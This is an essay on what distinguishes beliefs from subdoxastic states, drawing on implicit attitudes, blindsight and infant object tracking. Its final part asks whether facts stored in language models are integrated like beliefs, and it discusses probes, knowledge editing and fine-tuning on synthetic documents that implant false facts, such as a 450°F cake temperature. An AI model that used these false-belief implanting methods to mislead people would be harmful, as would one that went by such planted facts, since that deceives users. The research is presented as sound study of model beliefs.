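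These examples are good evidence against defining belief as a state that responds to all the evidence, or responds to it immediately. They are weaker evidence against Stich's criterion of integration. The teenager is stubborn about how much work a job requires, but he can use his opinion to decide whether to revise, what to tell his sister and whether his teacher is exaggerating. The fielder's state guides his running. Even if he believes that a ball landing by the fence will break a window, the state won't lead him to expect a broken window unless he first forms a belief about where the ball will land.

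### Do implicit attitudes respond to reasons?

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* claims that verbal and non-verbal states are both imperfectly integrated. Psychologists have studied this most closely in implicit attitudes, which are automatic evaluations that they measure without asking for an opinion. In the Implicit Association Test, for example, a person sorts faces and words using two keys. If she responds faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do, psychologists take this as a sign of an automatic preference for white people, though she may sincerely reject that preference.

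Many psychologists have regarded implicit attitudes as associations, like the one that brings pepper to mind when somebody mentions salt. We would expect to weaken an association by presenting the two things separately or pairing one of them with something else, not by arguing against it. In *Attitude, Inference, Association* (2016), Eric Mandelbaum argued that implicit attitudes change in ways that associations can't explain, and that they are beliefs with the structure of propositions. Part of his evidence is that people's automatic evaluation of a stranger can be favourable when the stranger is disliked by someone they dislike, as if they had reasoned that their enemy's enemy is their friend. If the two negative associations simply added up, people should have a doubly bad impression of the stranger.

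Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) tested logical form in studies with 3,928 participants. People read statements such as "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere", where Ibbonif was an invented character. They then saw either the square or something else. When the square appeared, it followed by modus ponens that Ibbonif was sincere, and both participants' stated opinions and their implicit evaluations reflected this. When it didn't appear, some people wrongly concluded that Ibbonif wasn't sincere, and implicit evaluations reflected this common mistake too. An association between name and word can't explain that result, because the name had appeared next to the same favourable word in both cases.

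Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) found that an explanation could reverse a first impression. Their participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, damaged their property and carried off "precious things". To measure participants' implicit, or automatic, evaluation of him, the researchers showed his face just before an unfamiliar Chinese character and asked how pleasant the character was. Participants then learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children. This evaluation changed from negative to positive, but it didn't reverse when participants instead heard about an unrelated good deed. The effect appeared in seven experiments and lasted at least three days. In 2017, Mann and Ferguson found it again when people heard the explanation two days after the original story.

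Both findings have held up in repeated studies, though mostly by the teams that first reported them. They also concern fictional people whom participants had just learned about. Old prejudices may be less responsive. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tried nine brief procedures for reducing implicit racial preferences, with 6,321 participants. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect when the researchers retested people several hours or days later. Bendaña and Mandelbaum attribute this kind of relapse to copies of the prejudice in stores that the procedure didn't reach. Alternatively, the procedures may have changed only what was on people's minds during the first test.

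Other automatic reactions seem to disregard the word "not". Paul Rozin and colleagues reported in 1990 that people were reluctant to consume sugar from a bottle labelled as *not* sodium cyanide. In a 2013 experiment by Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan, some imaginary creatures started a pleasant melody and others stopped it. People said they preferred the creatures that started it, but their implicit evaluations depended on whether the creatures appeared with the melody, not on whether they started or stopped it. In 2017, however, Xiaoqing Hu, Bertram Gawronski and Robert Balas found that implicit evaluations of medicines did depend on whether the medicines caused or prevented an illness, so it isn't clear how general the earlier finding is.

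In *Neither Fish nor Fowl* (2015), Neil Levy argues that implicit attitudes have propositional content and take part in some inferences, but respond to other mental states too patchily to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". That description fits the evidence better than treating them as pure associations or full beliefs.

The positive results also may not show that implicit attitudes serve as premises in reasoning. A participant who reads about Ibbonif can consciously conclude that he is sincere, and this conclusion may then produce a favourable automatic reaction. If so, reasoning has influenced the attitude, but the attitude hasn't served as a premise. The reaction to an enemy's enemy is better evidence, but people may be reasoning from a conscious dislike of the enemy. To show that a prejudice has the range of a belief, we would need to find that it combines with many unrelated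 beliefs while the person sincerely denies it.

### What would count against Stich

Stich's claim was about *potential* inferential connections, so Lewis's mistake about the railway doesn't count against it. But if every failure to connect beliefs could be treated as an unused potential, nothing could refute the claim, so we need to say when a failure would count against it.

Suppose researchers teach people a new conditional about something they already believe and can report. They check that people understand both premises, remind them of both, give them time and pay them for correct answers. If people still regularly failed to draw even simple conclusions about a wide range of subjects, their beliefs wouldn't have the inferential potential that Stich attributed to them. A few persistent failures would be weaker evidence against his view, since fear or self-interest might explain them.

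Stich's view would also be threatened if subdoxastic states turned out to combine widely with beliefs in inference. We could teach viewers of random-dot stereograms that if a certain dot is displaced by five arcseconds, the library is shut. If they then came to believe the library was shut whenever the dot was displaced, without being told of the displacement or inferring it from the depth they saw, the state that registers disparity would be far less isolated than Stich thought. The experiment would need several such conditionals, because enough training on one might merely give viewers a new habit.

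### A sharp line, a gradual one or more categories

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, warns that if we invent a new kind of state for every puzzling behaviour, we will end up with a great many. He points out that we already have several. Considered judgments are highly integrated and easy to report. Standing beliefs are a little less so, and some become explicit only when circumstances call for it. Other beliefs are obvious consequences that the person hasn't yet drawn. Stich's subdoxastic states rank below all of these. If what a woman says conflicts with one of her standing beliefs, the conflict alone doesn't require a further category.

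A category such as alief would be worth adding if its members behaved alike in ways that set them apart from both beliefs and subdoxastic states. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler supposed. The experiments give some reason for caution, since participants' dislike of the supposed burglar disappeared when they heard about the fire, while fear of a glass floor can survive any amount of reassurance. If these are both aliefs, we can't tell whether a good reason will change a state just from knowing that it is an alief.

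A sharp boundary has the opposite problem, because it would force us to put every implicit attitude on one side or the other. Schwitzgebel's in-between cases are a reason not to do this. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he observes that plausible criteria sometimes conflict, and he lets practical considerations decide how to classify the cases where they do. For instance, someone deciding whether a manager is fit to interview job applicants needs to know how he treats their applications as well as what he says about equality.

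A graded boundary fits Stich's own account of isolation, and the cases at either end remain distinct. Lewis could use his belief about the railway to plan a walk, correct a map or win an argument, while Dora uses her rule only to speak and understand English. Implicit attitudes probably fall at various points in between, and we can locate each one by finding out which conclusions it helps a person to reach.

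## What work can states below belief do?

A man who believes there is ice on his back step can use that belief in several ways. He steps over the patch each morning out of habit. When he hears that the postman is coming round the back, he concludes for the first time that the postman may slip. When he sprains his ankle and wants something cold for it, he knows where to look. If he looks closely and finds that the ice is really a sheet of clear plastic, he gives up the belief, and he no longer worries about the postman or hopes to treat his ankle with the ice.

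A person's belief can guide a fixed response, support a new inference, serve a new goal and be abandoned when unexpected evidence contradicts it. A state could do one of these things without doing the others. In Evans's example, the rat's state only makes it avoid a food.

### Links between words

On pages 80 to 82 of *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor describes how a system could seem to have knowledge that it lacks. Someone who has just heard the word "spy" may recognise "bug" more quickly. She seems to be using her knowledge that spies hide microphones, and if so, her language system isn't encapsulated.

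Fodor instead proposes that the mental lexicon, the mind's store of words, is a network. When a listener recognises a word, activity spreads along links to other words, so the listener can recognise those words from less auditory evidence. If "spy" is linked to "bug", the language system will behave as if it contained the information that spies have to do with bugs. But the link contains no information about what spies do with bugs, and would work the same way if spies were known for fearing insects. A listener who *believes* that spies plant bugs can infer, on finding one behind a picture, that a spy has been in the room.

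Experience builds these links. Fodor adopts the old associationist idea that words become connected when the things they refer to often occur together. So a person's experience gradually changes her lexicon, even though she can't use her beliefs to direct it at any given moment. In 2013 Jennifer Rodd and colleagues found that some of this learning can be quick. People who encountered a word's less common meaning once were more likely to think of that meaning about 20 minutes later.

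Links can therefore change, but not in the way beliefs do. If a retired agent tells the listener that spies never use bugs, the listener may give up her belief that they do. But the link between the words "spy" and "bug" will presumably get a little stronger, because she has just heard them together.

### What happens when a word has two meanings

In experiments published in 1979, David Swinney tested whether context controls which meanings of a word become active. People listened to passages such as one about a man who found spiders, roaches and other bugs in his room. While they listened, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide quickly whether it was a word. People make this decision faster when the word is related to one they have just processed, an effect called priming. The priming here is cross-modal because they hear one word and see the other.

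Onifer and Swinney (1981) summarise the results in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*. When the letters appeared just as the ambiguous word ended, people responded faster to words related to either meaning, including "spy" as well as "ant". When the letters appeared four syllables later, people responded faster only to words related to the appropriate meaning. The listeners had good reason to think that the passage was about insects, but the other meaning still became briefly active.

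Another possible explanation was that people try a word's meanings in order, starting with the most common, and stop when one fits. In Swinney's experiments the two meanings were about equally common, so some listeners might have started with one and some with the other, and the averages would then show an advantage for both. Onifer and Swinney therefore chose words with one meaning that at least 75 per cent of people thought of first. If listeners did try meanings in order, they should have stopped at this one when the sentence supported it, and the rarer meaning should have had no effect.

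Onifer and Swinney tested 64 students. In sentences that supported the common meaning, words related to either meaning had an advantage of about 34 milliseconds as the ambiguous word ended. A second and a half later, words related to the common meaning still had an advantage of 29 milliseconds, while those related to the rarer meaning had none. Selecting a meaning may take much less time, since Onifer and Swinney cite a study by Greg Simpson in which the rarer meaning had no effect after only 150 milliseconds.

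On Fodor's reading, the links produce the same response whether or not it is useful, and a later process that can use the context discards what doesn't fit. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity have led other researchers to doubt that the stages are so separate. *Words in context* reports that individual words and the wider context take effect at similar times, and that context can weaken the effects of individual words. If so, the lexicon is less encapsulated than Fodor thought. But context could influence how strongly "spy" activates "bug" even if activating "bug" is all the link can do.

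### Seeing without believing

People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, may say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported on one such patient, DB. They flashed a light in his blind area and asked him to guess where it was. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements only weakly matched the light's position, but he did clearly better when pointing. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance, and did better with larger figures. DB insisted that he had been guessing. Researchers call this ability blindsight.

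Blindsight can guide more than one kind of response, since DB could point or name a letter. But the experimenter had to tell him there was something to guess about, and usually gave him a forced choice, in which a person must pick one of the answers offered even if he thinks he has no idea.

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey gave another patient, GY, a new goal by letting him bet money on his answers. He answered correctly on about 70 per cent of trials with his blind field but bet high on only about half of his correct answers. The information that guided his answers evidently had little effect on his bets. But he may have had some confidence in his answers and bet low because he disliked losing.

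In a different task, a striped pattern appeared in the upper or lower part of GY's visual field, and he had to name the location where it *wasn't*. In effect, his instructions were two conditionals: if it is above, say "below", and if it is below, say "above". *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008) reports that he could follow them in his normal field, but that in his blind field he tended to name the pattern's real location. He made more of these mistakes when the pattern had higher contrast.

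*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes his performance in this task as at chance. Chance performance could mean that the visual information didn't reach the process that was following the instruction. The original description instead suggests that the information still affected his answer but kept producing the old response, more strongly when the signal was stronger. In either case, he couldn't combine the information with a simple rule he had just understood.

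### Is blindsight just poor sight?

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. A patient with only a faint and unfamiliar impression of a stimulus may say that he saw nothing, because he requires a clearer impression before he will say "yes". A forced choice removes this obstacle, since he has to choose an answer however faint his impression.

The way researchers ask about awareness affects the results. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, asked a patient called SL to judge the orientation, colour, contrast or motion of stimuli in her blind field. Her guesses were better than chance when she could describe each trial only as "seen" or "guessed", but when she could use a scale with several degrees of clarity, she did better than chance only on trials where she reported some awareness. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues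 (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR in their first two experiments, but the third, which used a finer scale, suggested that she had weak conscious vision.

Other findings are harder to explain by caution about saying "yes". Researchers can measure how well someone distinguishes a stimulus from its absence separately from how willing he is to report one. Derrien and colleagues describe evidence that, even after accounting for this willingness, blindsight patients are more sensitive in forced choices than when they say whether a stimulus is present. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same difference in two monkeys with damage on one side of the primary visual cortex. The monkeys answered with eye movements, and the difference didn't appear when they saw barely visible stimuli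 on the unaffected side. But the damage might also make a patient's standard for saying "yes" unstable, which would lower his measured sensitivity in the yes–no task.

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they reply to Phillips that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than we would expect from the patient's ability to discriminate stimuli. This more modest claim fits the evidence better than the view that all blindsight is wholly unconscious or the view that it is just poor sight.

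If Phillips is right about a particular patient, the patient may have a weak belief about the stimulus that he is reluctant to express, and we would learn little about subdoxastic states from his case. But GY's difficulty with the reversed instruction would still be strange, because a person with faint ordinary vision should find it easier to say the opposite as the pattern becomes clearer.

A patient can also form a belief indirectly. Suppose DB sees from his scores that his guesses are usually right. If he then notices himself guessing "X", he can infer that there is probably an X, much as a linguist infers facts about her grammar from how sentences sound to her. In 1995, Ned Block imagined a patient who learns to prompt his own guesses, so that he finds himself knowing what is in his blind field. This patient could use the information for any purpose, but only because he had acquired a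 belief.

### Objects behind a screen

Adults can follow several moving objects at once without thinking about what they are. *Prediction processes during multiple object tracking (MOT)* describes one explanation, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman, in which the visual system opens a temporary "object file" for each object. The file records the object's location and may include features such as its shape or texture. Many psychologists think infants have a similar system.

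Fei Xu and Susan Carey tested this in 1996. In one of their experiments, an infant saw a toy come out from one side of a screen and go back, then a different toy come out from the other side and go back. Xu and Carey then removed the screen to reveal either two toys or only one. An infant who expected two should have looked longer at the single toy. Twelve-month-olds did, but 10-month-olds didn't. The younger infants did look longer at the single toy, though, when they had first seen both toys at the same time.

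This suggests that 10-month-olds could use location, but not the difference between the toys, to work out that there were two things. Their eyesight doesn't explain the failure. *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender* distinguishes perceiving a difference from representing two individuals. An infant may notice that a duck looks different from a truck and still form no expectation about how many toys are behind the screen.

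Infants are also limited in what they can do with location. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* reports that 4-month-olds accept larger changes in a hidden object's speed than older infants do, and don't treat an object that bounces out of sight as the same one when it reappears. It also points out that infants must use features over longer periods, since otherwise they couldn't recognise a toy that someone moved while they were asleep.

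Object tracking seems to guide actions as well as looking. In 2002 Lisa Feigenson, Carey and Marc Hauser let infants aged 10 and 12 months watch crackers go one at a time into two containers, and then let them crawl to one. Infants tended to choose two crackers over one and three over two, but they chose at chance between three and four, and even between three and six, probably because they can keep only about three objects in mind at once. So the infants could use what they had seen to get more food, a goal the experimenters hadn't trained them to pursue, but only with very small numbers.

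Infants also respond to surprises in a way that resembles gathering evidence. Aimee Stahl and Feigenson reported in 2015 that 11-month-olds who had seen a ball apparently pass through a wall tended to bang the ball, while those who had seen a toy car apparently float tended to drop the car. It isn't clear that the infants had revised any expectations, since an infant might explore a strange ball while still expecting every other ball to stop at a wall.

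Some researchers attribute the failures with features to a lack of communication between systems. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, report a recent proposal that errors arise when infants integrate the object-file system with a separate system for physical reasoning. This would fit Stich's suggestion that states in different special-purpose systems have little inferential contact. But Hildebrandt and colleagues question whether these experiments show that infants individuate objects at all, and consider whether learning about features could explain how long infants look.

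If infants do track objects, their object files come closer to belief than the links in a lexicon or the states behind blindsight. Object files contribute to expectations about scenes the infant has never seen, and both looking and crawling can depend on them. They fall short of belief because they support conclusions about where a few objects are and how many there are, but often not about what those objects are.

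### The cost of separate connections

Trying to make up for these limits with more specialised connections could take far more links than using a common store. Suppose a mind stores 1,000 contents, such as that the shop shuts at six, and has 200 uses for them, such as planning a walk or answering a neighbour. If any content might matter to any use, and each pair needs its own link, the mind needs up to 200,000 links. If every use can draw on a common store instead, the mind needs 1,000 links into the store and 200 out of it, or 1,200 in total.

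The difference also affects learning. Someone who finds out that the shop now has a back entrance needs up to 200 new links in the first arrangement and one in the second. If she later learns that there is no back entrance, she may have to undo all 200. If she missed one, she would walk round to the back of the shop while telling her neighbour that there is no door there.

The advantage of a common store is smaller than these figures imply if most contents have only a few uses. If each content has five uses, 5,000 separate links are needed, and if each has only one, 1,000 are needed, which is fewer than the common store requires. A measurement of retinal disparity may be useful for little except judging depth, so making it available for other tasks, such as planning, would bring little benefit.

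However, the count leaves out conclusions that depend on two contents together. A thousand contents form 499,500 pairs. Linking each content to each use doesn't by itself supply the conclusions that follow from these pairs, such as that the shop will be shut by the time the bus arrives.

The count also leaves out the work of finding the right item. A dedicated link delivers its content to the process that uses it, whereas someone planning a walk has to pick out a shop's closing time from everything else in the common store. This is Fodor's problem of relevance again, and having fewer connections doesn't solve it. Specialised links might help, however, if thinking of the shop brings its closing time to mind by association. The link would then retrieve the belief, and the person could reason with it.

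### How close could specialised states come?

With enough links, someone could behave in all familiar situations as if they had a belief they lacked. Suppose the man with the icy step has no belief about ice, but separate states make him step over the patch, warn visitors and fetch something cold for a sprain. Anyone who watched him only in situations these states covered would think he believed there was ice on the step.

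We could tell the difference by giving him an arbitrary new use for the information. Suppose he and his neighbour agree to meet on Tuesday instead of Monday if there is ice on the step. If he believes there is ice, he can conclude that the meeting is on Tuesday, but if he has only the specialised states, he can't, because nothing connects the ice with the meeting. As in the imagined experiment with the displaced dot and the library, we would need to try more than one arrangement and make sure he hadn't worked out that there was ice by noticing himself step over the patch.

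Another test is what happens when he changes his mind. If a visitor convinces him that the patch is plastic, a single belief about ice would stop supporting all of its conclusions at once, including ones nobody had mentioned, whereas separate states would have to change one by one. Even if he had the single belief, he might keep stepping over the plastic for days out of habit, but he would no longer expect the postman to slip on ice or think that the meeting was on Tuesday.

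## Are the facts stored in a language model integrated as beliefs are?

Researchers can give a language model the same two tests as the man with the icy step, an arbitrary new use and a change of mind. They can also, for example, insert a false fact into the model and record every number it computes while it answers, which nobody could do to the man.

### How a model stores a fact

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer changes the lists, and the last one gives a probability for each possible next token. The model's weights are the numbers that control these changes. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The lists that the model computes for a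 particular prompt are its activations.

A good model gives "Louisiana" a very high probability after "New Orleans is in". Its weights must therefore carry this information in some form, although nobody can find the sentence written in them.

Researchers read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train separately. To build a probe for truth, they run a few hundred true and false statements through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell from those activations alone which statements are true. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with truth.

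Researchers change stored facts in two main ways. In knowledge editing, they calculate a change to selected weights so that the model links the standard temperature for baking a cake, say, to 450°F instead of 350°F. Alternatively, they train the model further on text in which cakes bake at 450°F. (They can also put the claim in the prompt, which leaves the weights alone.)

### What would make a stored fact a belief

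Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what we read from the model be mostly true on settled questions its training should have taught it to answer. This is hard to establish. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that seemed to detect truth very well. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences. Accuracy also does little to distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states, since the state that registers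 binocular disparity is usually accurate too.

Coherence requires that the beliefs we read off a model be consistent, stay the same when we reword a sentence, and extend to compound sentences. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested one kind of coherence in models that are now old. They asked whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings, and counted a model as coherent if it said yes to all three. But a model trained on text about blackbirds' wings can answer the third question without inferring anything, and its answers can agree with each other just because each one is correct.

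Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way for every subject. This would make integration easier, because a single process could handle stored facts about both cakes and chess. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity in 2023. The pattern of activity that distinguished true from false statements about cities was different when the statements contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since without it we wouldn't know where to look for a belief on a new subject.

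Use comes closest to Stich's criterion. It requires the model to draw on the representation, in a role suited to belief, when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If we alter its activations so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. But one use isn't enough for inferential integration. If we alter a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model might continue with "is" instead of "are". That representation has a use, but it may be as narrow as that of Dora's rule.

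In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that we need to know what content a model represents, not just which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the model holds that content as a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability, and his long-term aim is a log of all the important attitudes a system has over time. On his account, a neural network's standing attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations.

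Such a log would need some account of integration, because a supposition and a belief can have the same content and differ only in how the system uses their consequences. Chalmers also allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, and he would attribute them to a thermostat. The thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees, but it can combine this with almost no other information, so his category would include many states that Stich would call subdoxastic.

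A third condition comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, in which Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that common sense takes beliefs to be functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. On this view, a person can gain or lose a single belief, we can say what it is about, and it can be what made her act even when another belief could have done so. The paper calls this "propositional modularity", which is unrelated to Fodor's modules.

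Ramsey, Stich and Garon compared two small networks. One had learned to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and the other had learned those 16 and one more. Each network stored all its sentences in the same connections, and the extra sentence affected weights throughout the second network, so no part of either network was the belief that dogs have fur. As Stich later summarised the argument, certain models of this kind are incompatible with the commonsense conception of belief. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes it as the most widely debated argument from such networks to the conclusion that there are no beliefs.

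Today's language models are much larger, but they also store many facts in the same weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed single facts by altering one middle layer, which might suggest that the facts are discrete. But a year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit.

Knowing whether a model stores its facts discretely wouldn't settle whether they are integrated. Dora's rule might be discrete, interpretable and causally active, yet it couldn't help her reach a conclusion about Chomsky. A network whose storage is thoroughly mixed might still draw all the right conclusions. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, denies that common sense has any view about how the mind stores beliefs. He suggests that we call someone a thinker because of how she solves problems, without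 knowing or caring how her mind does it.

### Two early failures

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported what they called the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When the training statements put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description about 97 per cent of the time. It was almost never right when the test reversed the order used in training.

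A person might also fail to recall a name from a description, as Lucille did, but she could still pick it out from several. The model failed the equivalent test, because it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. It could reverse a statement in its prompt but not one it had stored.

Later work suggests that the failure depends on how models learn. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues largely removed it by also training models on text with the order reversed. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models handled reversals better when the information was in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved when the training text included inferences a model had drawn from such a prompt. The reversal curse still applies to facts that appear in only one order in a model's training text, but it is no longer good evidence of a fixed limit on what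 models can do.

The second failure appears when a stored fact is changed. If an edit gives Jack a new father, that man's other children should become Jack's siblings. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and tested for them with about 5,000 edits. The editing methods of the time often changed the target fact without changing what followed from it, which is how we would expect the man with only specialised states about ice to behave. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

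A more recent method has done no better on a harder version of this task. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, used AlphaEdit, then among the best editing techniques, and found that it could establish a particular consequence of a new fact but not a coherent belief. The comparison is a little unfair because AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, and they wanted to implant whole stories, which they had to split into single sentences first. But they also found that further training could establish a coherent belief when editing could not.

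### One false fact and five tests

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, then had another model turn the description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. This technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

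The cake fact makes it possible to compare five tests, of which the fourth is Stich's.

| Test | An example |
|---|---|
| Direct question | What is the standard temperature for baking a cake? |
| Rewording | Is an oven at 350°F hot enough for a cake? |
| Ordinary consequence | What precautions against burns does a commercial bakery need? |
| Arbitrary consequent | If cakes normally bake above 400°F, the meeting is on Tuesday; otherwise it is on Monday. When is it? |
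| Dependent choice | Write the program that sets a smart oven for a cake. |

Models trained on the documents usually gave the implanted answer to direct questions, although facts that contradicted basic science or history were harder to implant. But success with direct questions and paraphrases is weak evidence of success on the later tests. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of kinds. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as the others, but did much worse on indirect ones.

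A model's answer could also change with the task. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the error in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. People's beliefs are sometimes fragmented too, but a person who had just used the law and then called it false would probably be embarrassed to have the inconsistency pointed out.

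To test ordinary consequences of the implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues asked models about safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning any temperature. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models generally answered in line with the implanted facts, whether they had been trained on the documents or given the fact in a persuasive prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

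These results are impressive, but a model may not have inferred every consequence itself. The description the documents were based on included some of the fact's likely implications, so the training text may have mentioned a few of these consequences. If a model has read that bakeries need thicker gloves, for example, it doesn't have to infer it. Other consequences may be similar enough to familiar ones that the same words come up together.

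Suppose a new baking temperature for cakes has been implanted in a model, and a prompt includes the conditional "if cakes are baked at that temperature, the meeting is on Tuesday", with the temperature filled in. No document about cakes would connect them with the day of a meeting, so the model could reach "Tuesday" only by combining the stored temperature with the conditional. Slocum and colleagues' three tests of generality all concern matters that an oven's temperature actually affects, so they don't settle whether an implanted fact can be used in as wide a range of inferences as a belief can. The missing experiment would be easy to run. It would need many different conditionals, with the implanted temperature sometimes leading to Monday and sometimes to Tuesday, and the model without the implanted fact should give the opposite answers.

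The last test is whether the trained models act on the implanted facts. When asked to program a smart oven or make a web page with a recipe, they usually did, though again less often for the most implausible facts. These tasks look very different from the documents, and a wrong temperature in a program has consequences that a wrong answer in a quiz doesn't. The state that produces the wrong temperature therefore has at least two quite different uses.

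Models trained with earlier versions of the method also sometimes brought up the implanted fact in answer to questions only distantly related to it. A strong association might have this effect, as "spy" brings "bug" to mind, but merely believing that cakes bake at 450°F wouldn't make a person keep mentioning it. Adding the ordinary web pages and putting a special marker at the start of each synthetic document reduced the effect considerably.

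### With and without written reasoning

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the test about the meeting, a model might write "Cakes bake at 450°F" and then "450 is more than 400, so the meeting is on Tuesday". Once the first sentence is in the text, the rest is like answering a question about a passage. Even so, Dora couldn't pass such a test with her stored rule, because the rule never gives her a sentence to reason from. Passing with written reasoning would therefore put an implanted fact well on the belief side of Stich's distinction. A correct answer without written steps would show that the model can also combine the two pieces of information internally.

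Most of the newer evidence comes from tests in which the model can reason in writing. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any false fact placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on new false facts. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 per cent before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts.

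This measure distinguishes using a claim from merely reporting it. Someone who says "According to the brochure, cakes bake at 450°F" may have no opinion about the right temperature. But people often believe something and also remember where they learned it, so the measure is stricter than a test of belief needs to be. Qwen cited the prompt more often for events after its training data ended, which it could have learned about only from the prompt.

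More reasoning doesn't necessarily weaken an implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-32B, to think critically for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before answering questions about six implanted facts. They also tried three other ways of lengthening its reasoning. None of these methods consistently made it give up the facts. In one answer about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

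This persistence raises a doubt about integration, though it could also be a sign of deep belief. The model had presumably read thousands of recipes that call for 350°F. If the implanted fact were well connected to everything else in its weights, a long search for contradictions should have found many. But people's beliefs can also survive the loss of their original evidence, as the students' opinions of themselves did.

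Results without written reasoning are more mixed. In 2025 Mikita Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. They then asked questions that required the models to combine the two facts, such as where the person's spouse was born. The models could do this with written reasoning, but when they had to answer immediately, they failed if they had learned the two facts from separate documents. They succeeded if both invented facts had appeared in the same document, or if one fact was invented and the other was one they already knew from their original training.

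Newer models do better with facts from their original training. Early in 2026 Ryan Greenblatt tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60 per cent of such two-step questions right and 34 per cent of three-step ones. The questions are unusual, so the model probably hadn't memorized many of the answers.

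So models can combine stored facts without writing anything down, but how well they do it depends on how they learned the facts, which shouldn't matter on Stich's picture of belief. The question about the meeting may be easier than Balesni and colleagues' hardest case, because the prompt contains the conditional and the model has to supply only one stored fact.

### Information that a model doesn't use

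A probe can find information that does not affect a model's output. Activations carry a great deal of information, and a classifier trained on enough examples may learn to detect some that the model does not use, as a doctor might tell a patient's age from an X-ray of a broken wrist.

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. For most kinds of fact, the probes classed the false claim as true and the original claim as false. But they did this almost as readily when the false claim had come from a prompt, and those models often stopped asserting the claim under pressure. So when a probe classed a claim as true, that didn't show that the model would keep asserting it under pressure.

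In a stricter test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from true statements. The probes caught most of the false facts. They missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier recent events. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected a trace of that difference, so the results don't show that the model disbelieved the facts they caught.

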